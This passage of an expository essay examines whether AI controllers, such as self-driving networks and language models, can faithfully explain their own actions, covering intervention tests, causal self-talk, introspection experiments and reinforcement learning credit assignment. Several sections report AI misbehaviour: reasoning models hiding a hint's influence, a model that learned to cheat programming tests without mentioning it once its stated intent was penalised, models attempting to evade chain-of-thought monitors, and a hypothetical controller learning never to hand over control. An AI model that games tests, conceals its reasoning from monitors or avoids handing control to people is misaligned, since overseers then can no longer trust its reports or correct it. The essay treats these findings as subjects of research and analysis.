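The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, the program finds natural runs in which the account's variables have the values the swap is meant to produce. It averages the activations from these runs and penalises the distance between that average and the patched activations. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy. On synthetic data, a modified version also made the maps more accurate on classes left out of training. But activations close to natural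 ones can still switch on a silent unit, and the method does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

A safeguard that takes less work is to list the units that are active after an intervention but never in normal runs. In the braking example, this list would contain u₃. The check is particularly useful when researchers choose an intervention's strength by hand, as Mini and colleagues did for the maze network.

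### When another part takes over

If an analyst removes a part and nothing changes, the part may still matter. Suppose a network brakes for the lamp L using a main unit and a backup in a later layer:

h₁ = max(0, L)
h₂ = max(0, L − h₁)
brake = h₁ + h₂

When the lamp is lit, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If the analyst deletes h₁, h₂ rises to 1 and the car still brakes. Deleting h₂ changes nothing, because it was already 0. An analyst who deletes only one unit at a time will conclude that neither is involved, although deleting both releases the brake.

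The interchange test at least shows that the account is incomplete. If h₁ alone passed the lamp's state to the brake, replacing h₁ with its value from a frame without the lamp would release the brake, but it doesn't. To find the backup, the analyst can repeat the replacement while holding the other units at the values they had before h₁ was changed. Holding h₂ at 0 releases the brake. A lit lamp with both units at 0 never occurs in use, so finding a backup may require putting the network in an unnatural state.

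Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical. The Sokoban network's 96 channels form 4,560 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits were redundant or had combined effects that are hard to enumerate.

### Certified fidelity

An analyst can try all 16 pairs for the car's two sensors, but has to sample for a network that takes camera images. Researchers often run a few thousand interventions and report one number. They may also check the number during the run, stop when it looks good, or search for failures, and each of these habits can distort the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a statistical method that accounts for them.

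The evaluator first states a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Each trial draws one of each and gives a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the account and the network agree. The guarantee concerns θ, the average score over both distributions. If the evaluator fixes the number of trials n in advance, the measured average θ̂ satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

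|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ]

With 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. This formula doesn't hold if the evaluator checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks favourable. Replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) gives a margin that holds for every n at once, and for 1,000 trials it is 0.095. A more complicated version accounts for how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in the experiments.

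The evaluator may also sample suspected failures more often, as long as the calculation gives those trials less weight. But in a matched comparison, plain random sampling had the lowest median number of trials, both to show that one account was poor and to certify that another was good.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial swapped a random selection of the remaining units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. A claim of 99% agreement therefore means little unless the evaluator also states which interventions were used.

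Rival accounts can also receive the same certificate, so it cannot be used to choose between them. In GPT-2 Small, a small language model, restoring 13 attention heads after a corrupted input recovered 97.2% of the normal behaviour on the task with names, and restoring only three recovered 96.4%. Both accounts received a certificate of at least 95%. An evaluator who tries several accounts and reports the best must also correct for the number tried, for example by dividing δ by that number.

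Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score reliably but does not establish that the account captures the causal structure. The method would also certify a non-linear map that matched a random network perfectly. A high average score also does not rule out a rare kind of input on which the account always fails, such as a lit lamp on an empty road.

### A checklist

Someone who has to judge an account of a controller's mechanism can ask for four things:

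1. Correct predictions for interventions that played no part in building the account. Taufeeque and colleagues provided some by editing the Sokoban network's weights. The new cases should differ in kind from the old ones, as new names do.
2. The scores of rival accounts on the same test. These should include an account in which interventions never change anything, and the same method applied to a network with random weights.
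3. The range of inputs and interventions that the test covered, and the kinds of map it allowed between variables and activations.
4. The share of behaviour left unexplained. This includes how often the account is wrong and in which situations, and how much of the network has no role in it, like the unlabelled channels of the Sokoban network.

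## Asking a controller to explain itself

If a controller could explain its own actions, much of the outside analysis might be unnecessary. The main difficulty is that a network can imitate a driver's explanations correctly and still give a false explanation of its own behaviour. Suppose the developer labels each recorded frame with a sentence giving the driver's reason, and trains the network to output a sentence along with its action. The driver braked only for obstacles, so every braking frame is labelled "There is an obstacle ahead". In frame 90, the road is empty and the network brakes because the lamp is lit, but it may well output the same sentence.

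### Four requirements and a robot arm

Rörbeck argues that a system needs four abilities to explain itself without human help:

1. **Causal knowledge.** It can acquire and use knowledge of what causes what, and keep this up to date.
2. **Self-inspection.** It can access, evaluate and modify its own knowledge.
3. **Confidence estimation.** It knows how certain each piece of knowledge is. For example, a model of a coin that has landed on heads slightly more often should predict heads with 52% confidence, not simply predict heads.
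4. **Reasoning.** It can derive new knowledge from what it already has.

Not every explanation needs the last two. A conventional program that logs which of its rules applied can correctly report why it braked, even though it doesn't estimate its confidence or learn. Rörbeck is interested in tasks with many steps in changing surroundings, where fixed rules would go out of date.

His best candidate is AERA (Auto-Catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which is not a neural network. It learns many tiny causal models, each linking a cause to an effect. In the example task, a simulated robot arm holds a cube and has to move a sphere to a new position. Its commands are move, grab and release. In one model, grabbing attaches an object to the hand. Another limits this to cases where the hand is empty and in the same place as the object.

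AERA chooses a command by working backwards from its goal. In one time frame, the goal "sphere at position 15" leads to the subgoal "hand at position 0", which leads to the command "move hand by −25". This chain explains the command. Predictions can also be traced. When AERA predicts that the hand will be empty, a viewing program can show that the prediction came from a release command and which model connected them.

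AERA meets the first requirement with its causal models and the second by storing them in a form it can read and change while running. It also tracks its confidence in its knowledge, and its backward chaining is a form of reasoning. Its explanation is faithful because AERA reports the same chain it used to select the command. An explanation by purpose is also a causal explanation here, because the calculation starts from the goal. The explanation can still be wrong about the world if the learned models are wrong.

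The demonstration is very small, with one simulated arm and a few objects whose positions AERA receives as numbers, not as camera images. A person used the viewing program to trace the explanations, so Rörbeck has shown that the necessary information is available, not that AERA produces explanations on its own. He considers it "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if it had that goal.

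*Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) proposes an extension in which the system also looks for anything that could block its plan and for ways to prevent this. In a hypothetical example, an agent walking to a water hole sees a dark shape on the path and throws a stone at it. The agent explains that if the shape doesn't move, it is not a snake and the agent can continue. At the time, AERA could not handle conflicting goals or competing ways to reach one goal.

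### Causal Self-Talk

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) tried to train a neural network to have a similar ability. Its reinforcement learning agent has a memory m that changes at every step. The researchers added a part that turns this memory into a readable message z, for example about where the agent believes an object is.

In the simplest design, the message has no effect on the agent. Like a probe's reading, it does not show whether the agent uses the information. The obvious remedy is to feed the message back into the network at the next step:

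m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t))

Here x is the new observation. But the message contains only information already in m(t), so training does little to make the network use the message.

Causal Self-Talk removes this redundancy. During training, the program sometimes replaces the agent's current memory with an earlier one but keeps the current message:

m′(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t′)), where t′ is earlier than t

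The agent has now lost what it learned since t′, and the message is its main source of that information. Roy and colleagues tried three alternative training targets for the agent: earning as much reward as possible, recovering the memory it would otherwise have had, or acting as it would have acted with that memory.

They tested this in a simulated house with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained an identical-looking duck with a made-up name, such as "dax" or "plork". The agent had to find the duck named in its instruction, and could see a duck's name only by entering its room and looking at it. The names stayed in place for the next attempt 90% of the time and were shuffled otherwise, so remembering them helped. The researchers trained the messages on the true locations of the ducks.

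Their weaker test of faithfulness was whether the agent next went to the room that its message gave for the requested duck. For the stronger test, they inserted a message naming a random room and measured how often the agent went there. All the designs did about equally well on the weaker test. On the stronger one, feeding the message back without the special training was barely better than chance, while all three versions of Causal Self-Talk did much better. When the messages were sentences instead of lists of locations, training on reward still worked best, copying the original actions had a moderate effect, and recovering the memory hardly worked.

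An important limitation of the strong test is that the inserted message worked only after the researchers reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode. They therefore showed that the message controls an agent that has forgotten everything else, but not that an agent with its memory intact relies on the message. The messages also had to contain everything relevant to the task, which is possible with four ducks but unrealistic on a road. They described only the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a complete answer to "Why did you do that?" might also include its goals and plans.

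### A network that experiments on itself

A controller might also learn about itself as outside analysts do, by disabling parts and observing the effects. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, calls this self-interventional learning. His main test system is an artificial network of 24 components whose roles are known but withheld from the learning program. The program switches off components, records how much the output changes, and fits a "self-model" that predicts the effect of changes it has not tried.

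For components i and j, the interaction is

J(i, j) = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

where C is the change in output when the program disables the components in brackets. J is positive for a unit and its backup, because disabling both changes the output far more than disabling either.

The program tested all 24 components individually and then some pairs. Testing 56 pairs instead of 4 reduced the average error on untested pairs from 0.034 to 0.015. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the recorded results among the pairs. The error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, which shows that the self-model had learned something about the particular pairs.

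The self-model predicted the right direction of interaction for 58 of 60 backup pairs, but for only 18% of pairs in which both components had to work. Because most pairs did not interact, adding the two components' individual effects was more accurate on untested pairs, with an average error of 0.004 compared with 0.027 for the self-model. On selected pairs that did interact, the self-model had the lower error, 0.028 compared with 0.054, but a version fitted without any pair experiments did better still, at 0.021.

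Choosing which pair to switch off worked better with the self-model than without it, but the self-model was not significantly better than adding up the individual effects. In a separate test on an image-recognition network, a related method for choosing repairs did no better than trying repairs directly.

Whether the 24-component experiments involve a "self" also depends on how the term is defined. The self-model is a separate regression program built from decision trees, and the network it models does not use it to process inputs. It predicts effects, such as how much removing two components would change the result. These predictions could help a system choose a repair, but they do not explain to a passenger why the car braked.

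### Driving models that state their reasons

Driving models that output text are much closer to what a passenger would want. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model that produces a reason and a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training the model on a "Chain of Causation" data set, labelled partly automatically and partly by hand, and using reinforcement learning to make its reasons consistent with its driving.

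*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the design works:

1. A vision-language model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt.
2. It writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes.
3. A second network, the action expert, reads the first model's internal record of the images, motion, prompt and written reason.
4. The action expert turns random noise into acceleration and curvature values, which determine the path.

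The reason comes before the action but may not determine it, because the action expert can also use the images and motion directly. The text may add little to those inputs, and a similar problem arises when an agent's messages are fed back into its network. Rewarding consistency does not solve this, since a reason and a path can agree without one causing the other.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the reasons. They left the images unchanged, altered the model's text and recorded how far the planned path moved. In one kind of edit, a reason for moving left around a stopped truck became a reason for moving right. Because any change of wording might affect the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

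effect of meaning = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues tested four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. Changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. They say the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning after supervised training, so it may not be the version whose reasons the developers had aligned with its actions. The general result still held for Alpamayo-1.5, which did have reinforcement learning.

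A controller can be safe even if changing its text has little effect on its driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the text to "the road is clear", the car should still brake, but if it does, the text does not control the braking.

The stated reason could still be true. The model might detect a pedestrian, use this to plan its path and separately use it to write the reason. Editing the reason would then leave the path unchanged, even though the pedestrian did cause the braking. To check whether a reason is true, an analyst has to change the thing it refers to. Manalu and colleagues therefore also edited the camera images to remove objects the models had named, along with traces such as shadows, and had the models produce new reasons and paths. They did this for 425 cases across three models. From both experiments, they conclude that the stated reasons are only weakly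 connected to the driving.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests causal knowledge with questions about whether an object affects the car now, could soon affect it or is irrelevant. At a green light, for example, the light affects the car, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could soon affect it, and a parked van is irrelevant. Models must also plan a path for a changed scene, such as one with a red light. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance.

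Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to plan better paths for the changed scenes. With only 13 models, this comparison could miss a moderate relationship, and the reference paths were computer-generated rather than recorded from drivers. Even so, many models either overreacted to the described change or kept their original path, so a correct answer about a red light is poor evidence that the model would stop for one.

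### What language models leave out

Language models show the same problem when they answer questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. They looked at cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, which normally means the hint influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the others, the models wrote their reasoning as if they had reached the answer without the hint.

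A model's account of its method can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to do arithmetic and to describe it from different evidence, so the description did not have to match the calculation.

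Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that the text is then part of the calculation and not just a justification. They found that models in such cases had difficulty hiding what they were doing from someone reading the text. By contrast, a model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down.

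Training can also make reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the tests. It often wrote down its intention to cheat. When they penalised these statements, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer who rewards a car for giving reassuring reasons would run the same risk.

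### Experiments on introspection

A model might be able to report on its internal state even if it often fails to do so. This is hard to test because researchers usually don't know what the correct report would be. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) solves this by adding a known concept to the activations with a steering vector. It tells the model that this may happen, then asks whether the model detects an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

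At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an inserted concept, it never claimed to detect one. Because the hit rate is low, a "no" is weak evidence that no concept was inserted. A "yes" is more informative, although a true false alarm rate of about 3% could still produce no false alarms in 100 trials. If half of all trials had an inserted concept, a 20% hit rate and a 3% false alarm rate would make about 87% of positive reports correct. Some other model versions, including ones without the later stages of training, had many more false alarms.

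Another experiment in the same work is closer to asking a controller whether it meant to brake. The researcher put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had intended it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When the researcher had also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often answered that the word was intentional and gave a reason for it. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the visible text, but the reason was still invented, because the researcher had chosen the word.

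These experiments show a limited and unreliable ability to detect some internal states. They do not test whether a model can identify which of several inputs caused its action.

### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

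Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences people. The car that learned its reasons from a human driver has a similar fault, since its explanation matches what usually makes drivers brake, which may not be what made the car brake.

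People can act competently, and often learn from the results, while being wrong about their reasons, so a false self-explanation is not enough to show that a controller is incompetent. Thórisson holds that general machine intelligence needs to generate explanations internally, but this is a separate claim about learning.

People also give false explanations of their own actions, but that does not make a controller's false explanation any more useful to an accident investigator. Investigators already check drivers' statements against skid marks and video, and they can test a network much more thoroughly than a person by rerunning it with one input changed. Every car that uses the same weights may also have the same fault, so accepting a false explanation after one accident can leave the cause of many others uncorrected.

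### Testing a stated reason

To distinguish an explanation from a plausible story, an analyst changes the cited cause and sees whether the action changes. Suppose a car brakes and outputs "There is a pedestrian ahead". The analyst can test the reason as follows:

1. Save the controller's state, including its memory and any random seed.
2. Remove the pedestrian from the input and rerun the controller. If the reason is true, the car should brake less or not at all.
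3. Restore the pedestrian, remove an irrelevant object of similar size and rerun it. The car should still brake.
4. Change other possible causes that the reason does not mention, such as the dashboard lamp.

Editing the sentence is a separate test. The table shows what the two tests can establish together.

| Does removing the pedestrian change the braking? | Does editing the sentence change it? | What this suggests |
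|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pedestrian caused the braking, and the sentence can influence it too |
| Yes | No | The reason is true, but the sentence only reports it |
| No | Yes | The sentence influences the braking, but something other than the pedestrian may have produced it |
| No | No | The reason may be just a plausible story |

The last two results need a further check, because something else in the scene, such as a lit lamp, may also have been enough to make the car brake. The analyst can test this by covering the lamp before removing the pedestrian.

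The fourth step can also show that a true reason is incomplete. With the lamp off, removing the pedestrian releases the brake, so the stated reason passes the test. Turning the lamp on while the road is empty then makes the car brake again, which reveals a fault missing from the car's explanation.

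## Judging whether an action should be repeated

A car that gives false reasons for braking may still have learned to brake at the right moments. This matters for the stronger claim that a system unable to explain its actions cannot judge whether to repeat them. The reasoning is that nobody can tell whether an action will work again without knowing why it worked the first time. Two published arguments come close to this claim, though neither puts it in those words.

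### Minsky on opacity

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described a "Problem of Opacity", in which the knowledge in a network's numerical weights is not accessible to anything outside the network. If a rule-based program succeeds, its designer can credit the rules that applied, but a network's success depends on small contributions from thousands of weights. Minsky argued that past a certain complexity this makes learning harder, because it is "hard to assign credit for success". It is also hard to form new hypotheses when nobody ever stated the old ones.

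He expected such networks to learn more and more slowly and to fail at harder problems. But he didn't say at what size this would happen, and he conceded that the limit might be high enough for every practical purpose. Networks have since grown to billions of weights, which doesn't refute a limit of unspecified size but does make it a weak argument against any particular controller.

Minsky also thought that a system could be useful without being transparent. He expected most parts of a mind to work with almost no information about their own workings. Other parts would build rough models of them, mostly from their behavior, and those models could be useful even when wrong. He listed superstition, which he described as defective credit assignment, among the faults of human brains.

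### Thórisson's explanation hypothesis

Thórisson argues that a learner has to produce explanations for itself if it is to master many unfamiliar things without a teacher. He assumes a world with far more elements and relations than the learner could ever observe. His argument has eight steps:

1. The learner starts out knowing almost nothing about some new phenomenon and builds up knowledge by interacting with it.
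2. Its designers cannot list in advance what it will learn, so it must be able to construct new kinds of elements and relations.
3. Much of what it first comes up with will be wrong. Its ideas are therefore hypotheses, and it must be able to revise them.
4. To form sensible hypotheses, it has to pick out the relevant part of what it already knows. Nobody can work out beforehand what will be relevant, so the learner needs evidence and arguments for its choice. This is abduction, or reasoning from an observation to what would explain it.
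5. Some of its hypotheses will conflict, and learning succeeds only if the conflicts become fewer over time.
6. To settle a conflict, the learner has to evaluate how useful each hypothesis is for its goals, using arguments for and against. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.
7. Explanation is therefore necessary both for forming hypotheses and for choosing between them.
8. So general learning without a teacher depends on explanation.

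Thórisson also concludes from this that a general learner needs knowledge of causes and must be able to inspect some of its own knowledge. Eberding and colleagues summarise the hypothesis as requiring an agent to keep track of the "hows and whys" of its failures, which is the closest this literature comes to the claim about repeating actions. However, the hypothesis covers only general learners. If a controller that only keeps a car in its lane learned to do so without explanations, that would not contradict Thórisson's argument.

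### Whether the hypothesis is true by definition

The argument depends mostly on its fourth and sixth steps, and both rely on a broad meaning of "explanation". Thórisson counts any weighing of rival hypotheses against evidence as explanation, whether the arguments are explicit or implicit. By this definition, a rabbit that picks a safe path through a forest is explaining, although it cannot tell anyone about it. The definition is so broad that it is hard to see what a counterexample would look like. If somebody built a general learner that seemed to work without explanations, Thórisson could answer that it must be weighing hypotheses somewhere and is therefore explaining.

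He replies to several such objections, first saying that he uses "argument", "learning" and "reasoning" in fairly standard senses. One objection is that a learner might succeed without reasoning. He answers that he started from what the learner has to achieve, as an engineer would, rather than from a theory of reasoning. The learner has to store its knowledge in separate parts, so that it can find, compare and revise one hypothesis at a time, and it has to select evidence by its relevance to current goals. He argues that any mechanism that does this is the functional equivalent of reasoning. Another objection is that animals and neural networks learn without such high-level concepts. He answers that animals do meet the requirement, in more limited ways than people, but that networks do not. He thinks a trained network cannot address separate pieces of its knowledge, and that it stops learning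 once training ends.

The reply about networks gives the hypothesis some content, because a network that learned new subjects unaided without separate, addressable pieces of knowledge would refute it. For a fair test, researchers would have to determine whether the network has such pieces before seeing how well it learns, and Thórisson offers no procedure for that. The Sokoban network shows how hard this could be to decide. Researchers can edit its stored path segments one at a time, and where two segments compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Readers could disagree about whether to call this weighing alternatives or arithmetic.

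If an animal such as a rabbit can explain without being able to report, then a controller that cannot answer "Why did you brake?" may still have whatever learning requires. Thórisson's argument therefore supports, at most, a claim about what happens inside a general learner. It does not support the claim that a system must be able to explain its actions to people before it can judge those actions.

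### Learning from reward alone

Reinforcement learning puts the claim to a direct test, because its simplest algorithm judges actions only by the reward that accompanied them. Ronald Williams introduced this algorithm, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Let θ be the network's weights, τ a complete run and R(τ) the total reward of that run. The aim is to increase the average reward:

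J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

The gradient ∇J lists how much J would change with a small change to each weight. Because ∇P = P ∇ln P, it equals

∇J = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇ln P(τ; θ) = E[R(τ) ∇ln P(τ; θ)]

If the controller sees the whole situation s at each step, the probability of a run is a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses:

P(τ; θ) = P(s₀) Π_t π(a_t | s_t; θ) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

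The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the world do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇ln π(a_t | s_t; θ)]

After each run, the algorithm takes a small step in the direction this suggests:

θ ← θ + η (R − b) Σ_t ∇ln π(a_t | s_t; θ)

Here η is the step size. The baseline b is usually the average reward so far, so actions become more likely only after a run that earns more than this average.

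Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and brakes for a child with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, p is 0.5. The car brakes and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of ln p is 1 − p, or 0.5, so with η = 0.4 and b = 0 the weight rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of braking next time rises to 0.55. The calculation doesn't include why braking was a good idea, and it doesn't include any description of how cars or children move, since those terms dropped out.

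The same procedure could fix the fault that stopped the car in frame 90. Suppose the developers continue to train that network with a reward for distance travelled, and that it brakes with probability 0.99 when the lamp is lit and the road is empty. Over 100 such frames, it has a 63% chance of releasing the brake at least once. The lamp then goes out and the car drives on. Runs in which this happens early receive more reward, so releasing the brake in that situation becomes more likely, until the fault disappears. This process does not require identifying the lamp as the cause.

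The training algorithm, rather than the controller, evaluates whether an action should be repeated. A network with frozen weights can't do this because it responds to the same input in the same way every time. Only the network and its training algorithm together can learn from a result, and they can do so without an explanation.

The price is that a judgement based on one run is unreliable. If the car sounds its horn for no reason in the same run in which it brakes for the child, the update makes both actions more likely. This is superstition in Minsky's sense. It disappears on average, because if the horn has no effect on the reward, the expected update for using it is

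E[R − b] × Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ln π(a | s) = E[R − b] × ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = 0

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. But the average is over many runs, and an accident investigator usually has data from only one.

### Credit inside the network

REINFORCE treats the road as a black box, but not the network. To compute ∇ln π, the program uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and finds the effect of a small change to every weight. In the small braking network with h₁ = max(0, 2v − d), h₂ = max(0, v − 25) and brake = 0.05 h₁ + 0.1 h₂, h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 0 at 20 metres per second and 30 metres from an obstacle. The rate at which the brake pressure changes with each weight is then:

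- 10 for the weight 0.05, which multiplies h₁.
- 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the weight 2, which multiplies the speed.
- 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 for the weight −1, which multiplies the distance.
- 0 for every weight in or after the second unit, which is inactive.

Credit assignment for single weights is a routine calculation, however many weights there are. Minsky's worry still applies at a higher level. The calculated numbers are enough to improve the network slightly, but they do not express the idea of a two-second gap, which an engineer could test on its own or reuse in another vehicle.

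Evolutionary search can learn with even less access, without tracing credit through the network. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that adds random noise to all the weights, plays a whole episode and moves the weights towards the noise that came with high scores. On most of the Atari games tested, it matched an established reinforcement learning method that does trace credit through the network, but it used three to ten times as much data.

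### A casino where the record misleads

Reward can be a bad guide when whatever prompts an action also affects its result. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino that has two kinds of slot machine. Gamblers choose between them on impulse, unaware that they are influenced by whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino knows this and adjusts the chances of winning accordingly. The four situations in the table are equally common, and an asterisk marks the machine that gamblers choose in each.

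| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their impulse win with an average probability of (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15. An inspector who assigns people to machines at random finds that each machine pays out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, which satisfies the legal minimum in the example. Gamblers who notice their impulse and do the opposite win with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45.

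A gambler could never learn this from their own record, which shows 15% for both machines, so there seems to be no reason to change. The inspector's experiment doesn't help either, because it gives 30% for both. The useful comparison is counterfactual: among people about to choose machine 1, how many would have won on machine 2? Bareinboim and colleagues build this into a learning algorithm by recording the impulse before the action and comparing the machines' results separately for each impulse. In their simulations, the algorithm did better than standard ones that ignored the impulse.

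This example is often a good argument for causal reasoning, but it does not show that a learner needs an explanation. The gambler can succeed without knowing about the alcohol or the lights. An ordinary reward-based learner would also discover the 45% strategy if its designers gave it the impulse as an input and let it try both machines, though the designers do need to know that an impulse can carry information about the odds.

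Anyone who judges a controller's actions from logs can blame an action for harm caused by the situation that prompted it. Safety drivers take over from a self-driving car when they sense danger, so a log may show more collisions after takeovers than in ordinary driving even if takeovers prevent collisions. A controller trained on that log could learn never to hand over control.

### Actions that outlive their purpose

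Past reward is also a poor guide when the result of an action is no longer wanted. Psychologists test for this in animals by reducing the value of an outcome after training. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection that causes nausea. When the rats got the lever back, those that had worked for the food paired with nausea pressed less than those that had worked for the other.

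The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned from new results that pressing had become pointless. They must have combined their knowledge that pressing produces this food with their knowledge that the food is now bad.

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had lost its value, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing. Researchers call behaviour that persists in this way a habit. Not every study finds this effect of training length. De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments that failed to produce it in people.

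A policy trained by REINFORCE resembles the second group of rats. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for bringing parcels to a certain room, and the room then closes. The weights still favour the old route, and only a series of poor rewards will change them. A robot that can predict where the route leads and check whether anyone still wants parcels there can stop as soon as it is told the room has closed.

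This is the best case for a version of the claim about explanation. To judge an action before repeating it in changed circumstances, a system has to know the action's effects. But the effects are only one part of an explanation, and the robot could know them without knowing which inputs made it choose the route.

### Crediting an action with what it changed

REINFORCE needs many runs because it weights every action by the whole reward, including parts that the action did not affect. Suppose picking up a key is worth 1 point, but luck adds or subtracts 10 points in each run. After n runs with the key and n without it, the standard error of the difference in average reward is √(200/n). Reducing this to 0.5 points takes 800 runs of each kind. If the learner could subtract the luck exactly, one run of each kind would be enough to measure the key's value.

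Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) bring this subtraction into reinforcement learning in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the fixed baseline with one that uses information Φ from later in the run:

credit = R − V(s, Φ)

V(s, Φ) is the reward expected in situation s given Φ, which is information about how the rest of the run turned out. Φ must be independent of the action once s is known. It can include the size of a lucky bonus, but not whether a locked door later opened, because the door opens only for an agent with the key. A baseline that included the door's opening would already account for the reward behind it, and picking up the key would get no credit. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key, pass through a room full of apples, and then open a door. When the value of the apples varied a lot, an ordinary policy-gradient method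 had trouble learning to take the key, and the new method did much better.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?*, measure the contribution of each action to each reward directly:

w(s, a, r) = P(r | s, a) / P(r | s) − 1

P(r | s) is the probability of later receiving reward r when the policy chooses as usual in state s, and P(r | s, a) is the probability if it takes action a. Suppose an agent takes a key half the time, and reaches the treasure with probability 0.8 if it has the key and never without it. The usual probability of reaching the treasure is 0.4, so taking the key has a contribution of 0.8/0.4 − 1 = 1 and leaving it has a contribution of 0/0.4 − 1 = −1. If the agent also eats an apple with probability 0.9 whether or not it takes the key, taking the key has a contribution of 0 to the apple reward, however large that reward is.

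An earlier method measured how much an action had contributed to reaching a later situation, instead of a later reward. This can assign credit wrongly because a situation contains traces of past actions. An agent that eats an apple while holding the key could not have been in exactly that situation without taking the key, so taking the key would get credit for the apple. Meulemans and colleagues found that measuring contributions to rewards worked better than both this method and REINFORCE in tasks with long delays.

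A contribution score has the same content as a causal explanation in Woodward's sense, since it describes how the outcome would have differed with another action. These experiments are therefore evidence that some causal information makes judging actions more efficient, especially when rewards are late and luck plays a large part. The scores do not show why the agent took the key.

### Language-model agents that diagnose their own runs

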